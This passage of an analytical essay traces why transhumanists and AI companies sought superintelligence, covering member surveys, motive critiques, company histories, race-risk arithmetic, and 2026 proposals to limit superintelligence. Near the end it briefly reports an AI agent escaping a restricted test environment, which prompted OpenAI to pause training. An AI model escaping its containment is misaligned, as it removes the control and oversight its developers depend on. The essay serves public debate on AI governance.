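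These examples show that religious writing influenced some transhumanists, but Geraci claimed more. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he calls the belief in transcendent computers and uploading "the result of" Jewish and Christian beliefs about the apocalypse. To show that, one would have to find out whether people without that background are less likely to hold the belief. *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* (Hughes, 2007) reports that opinion polls found much more acceptance of biotechnology in Asia than in Christian countries. Biotechnology isn't superintelligence, but the polls suggest that people don't need a Christian culture to welcome changes to human nature.

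### What the surveys found about religion

Several groups asked transhumanists about their beliefs. The World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2004 and 2005. Hughes reported on these surveys and gave the 2005 figures on politics in an email, *Politics of the WTA* (Hughes, 2006). *Transhumanists* (Pellissier, 2012) summarizes an online poll that the Terasem Movement paid for. The Mormon Transhumanist Association (2011) published a survey of its members.

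| Survey | Size | Religion | Politics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World Transhumanist Association, 2004–05 | More than 1,100 respondents | 62% secular, 24% religious or spiritual | 38% left-wing, 22% libertarian (2005) |
| Terasem, July 2012 | 818 respondents | 81% not religious, 10% Christian | 54% liberal, socialist or Marxist, 27% libertarian |
| Mormon Transhumanist Association, 2010 | 120 members | 77% theist | On economics, 35% conservative, 33% moderate, 21% progressive |

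None of these surveys used a random sample. Pellissier, for example, found many of his respondents through the social media followers of two well-known futurists. But the first two surveys both found that most transhumanists were not religious. In the earlier one, 30% called themselves atheists and 16% agnostics. In a large 2007 survey of American adults by the Pew Research Center, atheists and agnostics together made up about 4%. Of the association's respondents, 93% expected progress to come from human accomplishment rather than divine intervention.

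Few transhumanists, then, thought they were doing God's work. *Transhumanism is Religion for Atheists*, published in First Things, argues that they wanted a substitute for a God they no longer believed in. It describes humans as "hard wired to believe" and cites a poll of another transhumanist audience in which 71% were atheists or agnostics. But the poll doesn't support this explanation, because a critic could also have called transhumanism religious if 71% had been devout.

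For *The Transhuman Heresy* (2005), William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist sympathetic to transhumanism, asked 435 people to read short stories about characters with futuristic plans and say whether each plan was a good idea. One character, a brain surgeon, wanted to have his mind scanned into a computer by a process that would destroy his brain. Of the respondents who had no doubt that God exists, 10% approved, compared with 28% of everyone else. For cryonics, the figures were 13% and 28%. Some believers said that God had already solved the problem of death, and one wrote that immortality "is only done by accepting Jesus".

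This fits Bainbridge's idea that churches and technologists compete to offer people the same thing. But he gave the questionnaire to people at a transhumanist conference and to students at religious colleges, so he could expect the two groups to disagree. His results don't show whether someone who loses their faith becomes more likely to want a superintelligence. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to find that out.

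Others make the religious explanation true by defining religion broadly. Horváth and Lovász, in *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, follow the philosopher William James and treat religion as a set of experiences that shape a person's identity. Under this definition, both transhumanism and mountaineering can be religions.

The sociologist James MacFarlane spent two years among people who promote human enhancement, observing, interviewing and surveying them. In *The Techno-centred Imagination* (2018), he concluded that transhumanists act out, in an extreme form, hopes and worries about technology that much of modern society shares. If he is right, explaining transhumanists may not require an unusual hidden motive.

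### Fear of death

Few of these writers would object to being told that they want to avoid death. Yudkowsky defended the wish in *Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism*. Most people think that life is good and death is bad, and on his website he asks why this should "flip" at a certain age. In his view, wanting to save a ninety-year-old from old age needs no more psychological explanation than wanting to save a child from drowning.

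That is a fair reply to anyone who treats the wish as a symptom, but it doesn't answer the more serious worry that people who fear death will believe too easily in a machine that can prevent it. Kurzweil, who hopes to re-create his dead father, is the usual example. Yudkowsky fits less well, because he had already been working toward the Singularity for eight years when he lost his younger brother in 2004, a death he wrote about with great bitterness.

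The surveys give little sign that death was the main concern. In 2005, 92% of the World Transhumanist Association's respondents thought it would be good if people could become many times more intelligent, and 80% thought the same about living for hundreds of years. In the Terasem poll, 85% listed brain enhancement among their top ambitions and 72% listed immortality. Among Pellissier's respondents, 53% chose curiosity as a main reason for wanting immortality and 44% chose challenges they wanted to tackle. More than half of the respondents were under thirty, which surprised Pellissier, who was sixty and had not expected young people to care about death.

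These answers can't rule out fear as a motive, because people may not recognize their own fear or may prefer to call it curiosity. But they are evidence against the claim that transhumanists want greater intelligence only as a way to stay alive.

### The importance of programmers

If a computer program decides the fate of the universe, programmers are the most important people who have ever lived. McCluskey said openly that this was part of the idea's appeal. In his December 1996 reply, Yudkowsky told the list, "if I say you're wrong, you're almost certainly wrong". When another subscriber joked that he wouldn't mind a small elite leaving everyone else in the dust as long as he was in it, Sandberg answered that this was "what most of us secretly think".

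Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, criticized the self-importance of his colleagues in the computer industry. In *One Half of a Manifesto* (2000), he attacked what he called "cybernetic totalism", which included the belief that computers would soon become ultra-intelligent masters of matter and life. He pointed out that chips kept getting faster while software stayed bloated and unreliable. He also thought that people who treat machines as independent beings give up responsibility for what they do with them.

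In the Terasem poll, 28% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with about 3% of American workers at the time. This gap would make sense if the story flatters programmers. But programmers also know more about computers than most people, so they might have noticed earlier where the technology was going. They also spend more time on the websites where Pellissier found his respondents.

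Comparing programmers with each other could help separate these explanations, by showing whether those who most want recognition are also the most likely to believe. In July 1996 Hanson proposed a similar test, which would survey Extropians and a control group about personality and other possible predictors. He guessed that Extropians mainly shared technical understanding and a real excitement about the future. The two large surveys of transhumanists had no control group.

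### Libertarian politics

Critics had good reason to connect the Extropians with libertarianism. The Observer (1995) counted Ayn Rand and the economist Friedrich Hayek among their influences, and one member of their mailing list recalled that the mix of transhumanism and libertarianism had been a major attraction. Hughes suggested that the two might go together because, if technology will produce the Singularity whatever happens, nobody needs governments or collective action to bring it about, and governments are too slow to prevent it.

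But the explanation works only for the Extropians. Most respondents to their 2002 poll were libertarians or anarchists. Among members of the World Transhumanist Association in 2005, 38% were on the left and 22% were libertarians of any kind. Hughes later wrote that the left outnumbered libertarians and conservatives by two to one in the association's surveys, but the 2005 figures were 38% and 24%. Dale Carrico, a scholar of rhetoric and a fierce critic of the movement, thought Hughes was making it look more left-wing than it was. He wrote in *james hughes flogs for robot cult* (2009) that only "a vanishingly small minority" of transhumanists wanted a basic income.

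Many members of the association may not have cared about superintelligence. Hughes (2013), in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, gives figures for support of singularitarianism in particular, from a survey of more than 400 readers of his institute's website. Support was 58% among radical leftists and 45% among everyone else. Hughes thought the difference might be because revolutionaries have long hoped for a sudden break that leads to a new social order. About half of the respondents identified with his own left-leaning version of transhumanism, so the survey is a poor guide to libertarians, but it does show that people can want a Singularity without being libertarian.

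Surveys count every member equally, so they don't reflect the greater influence of large donors. The billionaire Peter Thiel, a libertarian, was the Singularity Institute's principal backer. Hughes says that libertarians and Singularitarians campaigned in 2009 to push the left off the World Transhumanist Association's board, and then used Thiel's money to dominate the movement. Hughes was on the losing side, so his account calls for some caution. Still, libertarian politics may explain who funded the work much better than who wanted it done.

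In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker argues that technology billionaires like the idea of salvation through technology because it turns every problem into one their industry can solve, justifies endless growth, and promises an escape from every limit, including death. He also argues that many of the plans are scientifically impossible or very unlikely, which readers can check without knowing the billionaires' motives.

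### Eugenics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres trace the wish for very powerful AI to the eugenics movement, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. The acronym in the title of their paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), stands for seven overlapping movements, starting with transhumanism, Extropianism and Singularitarianism. They make the historical link through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society soon afterwards. They also think that today's enthusiasts still rank people by intelligence, as the eugenicists did. Critics often cite an email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians list in 1996, in which he claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologized for it in 2023.

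Huxley's support for eugenics is documented, and the email shows that at least one leading figure on the list had expressed racist views. But a movement's forerunners are a poor guide to its members' motives, partly because there are so many to choose from. One could use the same method to trace the wish for superintelligence to Marxism, because another forerunner, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, was, as Hughes points out, a Marxist who rejected the pseudoscience and authoritarianism of eugenics.

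Transhumanists mostly wanted parents to make their own reproductive choices. *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?*, a history by Jules Evans, quotes More as expecting couples to decide on their children's genes without an authoritarian government. In 2005, 76% of the World Transhumanist Association's respondents thought parents should be able to have children by cloning once it was safe. CGS's *Advocates for transhuman*, a page by critics of human genetic engineering, acknowledges that most transhumanists reject explicitly racist eugenics, but says they share eugenicists' "obsession" with creating superior human beings.

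That is a reasonable criticism of people who want to design children, but it applies less easily to people who want to build a superintelligence, which would make the differences between humans look trivial, as Yudkowsky expected. Gebru and Torres are more convincing when they object to particular people's attitudes than when they explain why anyone wanted to build the machine.

### Whether motives matter

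Carrico argued in 2007 that superintelligence, very long life and unlimited abundance were secular versions of the powers that believers attribute to God. A reader commenting on Carrico's blog as Utilitarian accepted that there were similarities, but answered that people have similar motives for taking homeopathic remedies and antibiotics. Studying why patients want to get well would not show that antibiotics work and homeopathy doesn't.

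Another commenter replied that nobody inside the movement was examining the arguments impartially, because it was a cult. The commenter recalled an SL4 member who wrote that he had "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to program an AI, and nobody on the list seemed to find this outrageous. Utilitarian agreed that the danger had been practically zero. But the commenter defined a cult as having a leader whom nobody may challenge, and Utilitarian couldn't find a single leader among people who criticized each other as much as Kurzweil, Bostrom and Yudkowsky did. The 1996 dispute supports Utilitarian, since members of the list bluntly told Yudkowsky he was wrong, and the next year he admitted they had been partly right.

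Motives do matter when someone has to rely on a forecaster's judgment. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that superintelligence will arrive within thirty years. A forecaster with nothing at stake would predict it 80% of the time if it was coming and 20% of the time if it wasn't. If she predicts it, the reader should raise the probability to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%.

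Now suppose that another forecaster wants it so badly that he would predict it 90% of the time in either case. The probability after hearing him is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 10%.

His opinion is worthless as evidence, but that is no reason to think superintelligence is less likely. The reader would still have to consider any arguments he gave.

In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci used the religious parallel to cast doubt on the forecasts themselves. He wrote that no apocalyptic vision has ever come true and asked why people should believe the latest ones. A long record of failure is a better reason for doubt than a suspicious motive. But Moravec and Kurzweil hoped for intelligent machines and immortal bodies at the same time and with much the same fervor. Machines have now proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, but nobody has uploaded a human being.

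## Which reasons the AI companies took over

The companies that built the theorem-proving machines adopted several of the early groups' reasons for wanting them, but not all, and took on a few of the groups' members. Unlike the people on the mailing lists, the companies also had to satisfy investors, customers and governments.

### From the summits to the laboratories

The best-documented meeting place was the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that the Singularity Institute, Kurzweil and Thiel founded in 2006. MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, an archive of the talks, says it regularly drew more than 800 people. According to Timelines, Thiel became a donor to the institute sometime between 2004 and 2009. In 2009 he sat on a panel with Yudkowsky. The New Atlantis, a magazine that covered the event, reports that after Thiel learned about the Singularity, it seemed natural to him to get involved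 and "save the world".

Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, argued with Yudkowsky online before he helped found DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014. In 2008 he commented on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a post in which Yudkowsky explained why he had stopped trying to build an AI quickly. Legg thought that making an AI Friendly would take longer than building the first powerful artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. If the institute insisted on solving the harder problem first, he thought, someone else would build AGI before it did. He preferred an AGI that would probably kill everyone to one that almost certainly would, so he wanted to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible.

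The next year Legg proposed a different kind of organization that would fund several promising teams, as a venture capitalist does, and drop those that made no progress. Once one team got close to succeeding, everyone would concentrate on making its design safe. That October he lectured on "Machine Super Intelligence" to fifty people at a British transhumanist meeting. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes Legg's last slide, which set out a frightening scenario for the early 2020s.

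Legg and Demis Hassabis, another founder of DeepMind, both spoke at the 2010 summit, and Legg joined Yudkowsky and Goertzel on a panel. A profile on the website of the Society of Petroleum Engineers describes Hassabis giving a talk in San Francisco that August and hesitating before he said "AGI". According to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, Hassabis met Thiel at Yudkowsky's conference and secured Thiel's backing for DeepMind. In February 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Less than two months later, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide shutdown of the kind of work these companies were doing.

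The links to Anthropic are looser. Chris Olah, who later co-founded the company, appeared at the 2012 summit in a session for young people on fellowships from Thiel. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who had helped create Skype, spoke at the summits in 2011 and 2012 and led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021.

Dario Amodei knew the institute's arguments ten years before he helped found Anthropic, but he doubted them. He took part in a phone call about the institute, and Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published the transcript. Tallinn put the chance of everyone dying in an AGI disaster "in double digits" and compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, that it might look quite different from what they imagined, and that the actions they associated with defusing it might even be the ones most likely to set it off. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation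 about MIRI strategy* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, who ran a charity evaluator and later joined Anthropic, told Yudkowsky that he and Amodei often called the institute's strategy bad.

Karnofsky had also suggested on the 2011 call that the institute sell something along the way, such as translation software. Profits would help the institute, and a working product would show that its ideas were sound. Tallinn said he cared about the final result, not commercial by-products, although he thought selling products was an obvious tactic for a startup. The AI companies sell products, as Karnofsky had suggested the institute do, and customers now pay for much of the research.

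### DeepMind's two steps

DeepMind's founders made I. J. Good's argument their business plan, which they described as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Hassabis told the *Observer* that he expected AGI to master cancer, climate change, energy, genomics, macroeconomics and financial systems. The list has the same weakness as Good's argument, because although curing cancer mostly requires knowledge, stopping climate change also requires governments to agree on who will pay.

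DeepMind's most famous scientific success is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) quotes Hassabis as saying that he now wants to build "the ultimate tool for science". But AlphaFold can't do much except predict molecular structures, so its success shows that AI can help biologists enormously, but not that they need a superintelligence.

Hassabis worries about a "race to the bottom" between the leading laboratories, and states are competing as well. He also uses the early futurists' vocabulary, saying that people will look back on the present as "the foothills of the singularity". Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) uses "singularity" to mean the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, which is close to what Good called an intelligence explosion.

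### OpenAI and the fear of someone else

OpenAI's founders began with the reason Vinge had given in 1993, that AI could not be stopped. In May 2015 Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk has said he was also motivated by Larry Page, Google's co-founder, calling him a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of digital minds. On that account, OpenAI began partly as a reaction against the wish for digital minds to succeed humans.

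In its launch announcement of December 2015, which listed Thiel among the donors, OpenAI promised to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would be important to have a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest when human-level AI came within reach. Within two years the founders feared each other as well as Google. In September 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that they wanted to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that the structure he wanted would let him become a dictator if he chose to.

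In its 2018 charter, OpenAI tried to address the danger of a race to build AGI. It promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, was careful about safety and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The promise was unusual, but OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified, and people who had refused to trust their own co-founder with AGI were unlikely to trust a competitor.

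OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, gives two reasons for building superintelligence despite the risks. They expected it to produce a much better world, because people face many problems that they "will need much more help to solve". They also thought that stopping its development would be risky and difficult. In their view, the benefits are huge, the cost of building it falls every year and more groups keep joining in, so a ban would need "something like a global surveillance regime" and might still fail.

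In a 2023 post, OpenAI based its case on Good's reason and Vinge's. Vinge's reason is odd coming from OpenAI, because OpenAI was one of the groups whose growing number made the technology hard to stop. The post also weakens this reason a little by proposing an international authority to inspect large projects and track their computing power, since an authority that could do that could probably enforce a temporary ban too.

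In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) gave more weight to who will hold power. He wrote that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold power in a decentralized way, and that he wanted the second, with truly general AI in as many hands as possible. This addresses the worry that a few people will keep the benefits for themselves. But people who use a superintelligence through OpenAI's products don't control it, since the company can change or withdraw it. Altman also wrote of working with other AGI projects at times to solve safety problems before going further, though he didn't repeat the charter's promise to stop competing.

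Money is a larger part of the reasoning than it was in 2015. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 because training large models cost far more than donors would give. In 2026 Altman acknowledged that it looked "weird" to buy huge amounts of computing power while revenue was relatively small, and said he did so because he believed in universal prosperity. He may be sincere, but the spending also creates a new reason to continue, since a company that has promised to pay for data centers can't easily decide that superintelligence should wait.

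The AI companies did not take over Yudkowsky's early hope of learning what is worth doing. Altman said in Business Today (2025) that "the north star" should be to help people achieve their goals, whatever those are. He used to be more interested in the other early reasons. In *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, he guessed that humans could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away, or work out how to merge with it.

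### Anthropic's calculated bet

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic acknowledges that its position is peculiar, because it is developing a technology it considers potentially one of the most dangerous in history. It calls this "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company thinks it better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

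Yudkowsky gave nearly the same reason in December 2004, but he wanted the careful builder to win once, after which a Friendly AI would protect everyone. Anthropic expects to share the frontier with rivals for years and to influence them through its research, example and advice to governments. To do that, it must keep up with them, which requires revenue. Anthropic's constitution says that commercial success serves the mission and that the company must be willing to give it up when the mission requires.

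In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei set out the benefits he hoped for. He thought rapid progress in biology was possible despite the limits on what intelligence can do, and suggested that medicine might double the human lifespan to about 150 years. This is a milder form of the old argument from death. He avoided the word "singularity" and thought it dangerous to describe practical goals in religious terms.

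Amodei was much less mild about rivalry between states. He proposed that a coalition of democracies should get ahead in AI, keep advanced chips from its adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would then offer to share the benefits with countries that stopped competing with it. Good had imagined in 1962 that American and Russian machines would make peace by merging, but Amodei expected peace to come from one side being stronger. A government that expects to lose such a race has a reason to cut corners or attack before the coalition's lead becomes decisive, as Gubrud had feared with nanotechnology.

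### Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The newer entrants mostly offer superintelligence as a product. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta wanted to give everyone their own superintelligence to help them pursue their own aims. He contrasted this with companies that wanted to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on handouts. *Narrative power in the AI era*, by the investment firm Foundation Capital, argues that calling the division a superintelligence laboratory helped Meta justify its spending and recruit researchers, who would find superintelligence more inspiring than selling advertisements. Foundation Capital was guessing at Meta's motives, but the two explanations are compatible.

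Microsoft set up its own superintelligence team in November 2025 under Mustafa Suleyman, who had founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Legg. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks* reports that Suleyman wants a "humanist superintelligence" that works in the service of people. Good had asked for the same thing in 1959, and in both cases the aim is easier to state than to build into a machine. Microsoft also had a commercial reason, which was to depend less on other companies' AI.

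Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, is the exception. When he launched it in 2023, he said it was meant to understand the true nature of the universe, which is close to what Yudkowsky wanted from a superintelligence in 1996. Musk also argued that an AI made as curious as possible would be good for people, because a universe with humanity in it is more interesting than one without. He was assuming, as Yudkowsky once did, that a mind devoted to truth will treat people well. More recently Musk has stressed abundance. Fortune quotes him as saying in 2026 that AI and robots will make so many goods that "money will stop being relevant".

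### Whether it helps for a careful builder to enter the race

Anthropic's bet and OpenAI's original purpose rest on the same claim, that the world is safer if someone careful builds superintelligence first. Suppose that without the careful builder, the leading company would build a superintelligence with a 40% risk of catastrophe. The careful builder would run a risk of 20% and has an even chance of finishing first. If its entry changes nothing else, the overall risk falls to

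0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 30%.

But competition may make everyone hurry. If it raises the rival's risk to 50% and the careful builder's to 30%, the total is

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 50% = 40%,

and all the benefit has gone. With only a one-in-four chance of finishing first, the careful builder would raise the total to 45%. In general, let *r* be the rival's risk without the new competitor, *r′* its risk with one, *c′* the careful builder's own risk in the race, and *w* its chance of winning. Entering reduces the total risk only if

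*w* × (*r′* − *c′*) > *r′* − *r*.

The left side is the benefit from the chance that the careful builder wins, and the right side is the harm it causes by making its rival hurry.

The argument for one careful builder has led to at least four competitors to DeepMind. OpenAI's founders started it because they distrusted Google, DeepMind's owner. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, Musk started xAI after falling out with OpenAI, and Sutskever left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence. The founders of each company could reasonably think they were more careful than the last, but each new company also gave the others another rival to worry about.

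Product launches have had a similar effect. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 pushed Google to rush out a competitor. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude that spring but kept it for research, partly to avoid speeding up the field. It released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. Waiting was careful and probably limited the harm. The release also shows how competition changes a careful company's decisions, since other companies' releases of similar models made it acceptable to release Claude.

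Staying careful is hard for the same reason. In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that one-sided commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. He may well have been right that stopping alone would achieve little. But if a careful company will be only as careful as its competitors allow, *c′* moves toward *r′*, and the case for entering weakens.

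The formula leaves out two benefits of having a careful company at the frontier, and either could outweigh a modest amount of extra hurry. After Anthropic published its first safety policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones, so a careful company can make others more careful without finishing first. It can also study dangerous behavior in the strongest models, which outsiders often can't.

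Yudkowsky made a different objection to the claim in a 2008 post. He thought that people who told him less careful projects would get there first could vividly imagine a rival's success, but not their own mistake "followed by six billion thuds". He had reasoned the same way until he realized that he was "not being graded on a curve", and that even the best available project could kill everyone. Legg answered that a lower risk is still better than a higher one. He is right if someone is certain to build the machine, but if people could prevent it, a 20% risk of killing everyone is terrible, no matter how much riskier the competing projects would have been.

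Every company also has a strong incentive to believe it is the careful one. Altman wants people to see OpenAI as "the most responsible company", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), and Anthropic's bet rests on the assumption that it is safer than its rivals. They can't all be right, but by this argument, every company that believes it is the careful one should go faster.

### The limits proposed in November 2026

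On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI should maximize human empowerment. They gave this belief as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. They also wrote that competition between companies drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, and that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems.

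*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes two principles that Altman and Brockman proposed. The first is to limit how far superintelligence exceeds human abilities, with limits that can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that a company should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before it passes each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its own future, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment.

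This is a change from 2023, when OpenAI treated the difficulty of stopping as a reason to build. It also rejects what some of the early enthusiasts wanted most. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the warning that even a perfectly aligned AI, one with the goals its makers intended, might be beyond human control if it was "vastly beyond our understanding". In 1996, Yudkowsky was looking forward to a mind beyond all human understanding.

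OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p*<sub>n</sub> to the *n* words that actually come next, its perplexity is

(*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>n</sub>)<sup>−1/*n*</sup>.

A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. The measure is precise and easy to compute, and it works for comparing models on the same text. It is less suited to setting a limit "relative to people", because even small language models from several years ago predicted the next word better than people do, though they were far less intelligent. Somebody therefore has to decide which score is too far beyond people. OpenAI says the first threshold should depend on whether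 people can still monitor what the models do, which is a better test but harder to quantify.

Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Because of these gaps, the education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if companies and governments fill in the missing parts, but until they do, the proposal doesn't restrict anyone.

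Both leading companies offered some evidence that they would accept a disadvantage. Constantin reports that after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, at what it called "a real competitive cost". Amodei published an essay on the same day as Altman and Brockman, calling for a "speed limit" on AI development. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These delays are worth having, but a six-week delay is much easier to accept than giving up superintelligence.

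### The Statement on Superintelligence and the polls

A year earlier, a much larger group had asked for a stricter rule. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence on October 22, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". According to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists in the world.

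Altman and Brockman also want proof of safety before each step. The main difference is that the Statement would forbid anyone to build superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, whereas OpenAI would keep building up to a threshold that nobody has set. The Statement also gives the public a veto. OpenAI says society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but it doesn't say how society would make that decision.

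Several signatories answered Good's reason. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the actor Stephen Fry as saying that people don't need superintelligence to get the most out of AI, and others wanted controllable tools for particular problems in health and energy. AlphaFold, which is such a tool, supports their view. The proteins that OpenAI's general-purpose models designed in 2026 support it less, because some useful tools now come from the same general systems that worry the signatories.

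The institute released a poll with the Statement. Two other surveys from 2025 give it context, one by YouGov for the British campaign group Control AI and one by the Pew Research Center.

| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 2,000 American adults | Whether superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable | 64% said it should |
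| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | The same | Whether they support the present unregulated development of advanced AI | 5% did |
| YouGov for Control AI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Whether to outlaw the development of "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% in favor |
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 5,023 American adults | Whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited |

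With 2,000 respondents, the sampling error in the 64% figure would rarely exceed about two percentage points, so the wording matters far more than the sample size. Few people would say that a company should build something before scientists agree that it is safe. The British question is a tougher test because it asks about a ban, and a majority still said yes. But both sponsors campaign for restrictions, and Pew's question isn't about superintelligence.

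Max Tegmark, the institute's president, overstated his own poll when he said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure includes everyone who did not support unregulated development, and some of them may have had no opinion or may have wanted a race with rules. The polls show that most people want proof of safety first, but they are a poor guide to how much people would give up for it. Someone who had just read that superintelligence might cure her cancer, or that a Chinese company was about to build it, might answer differently.
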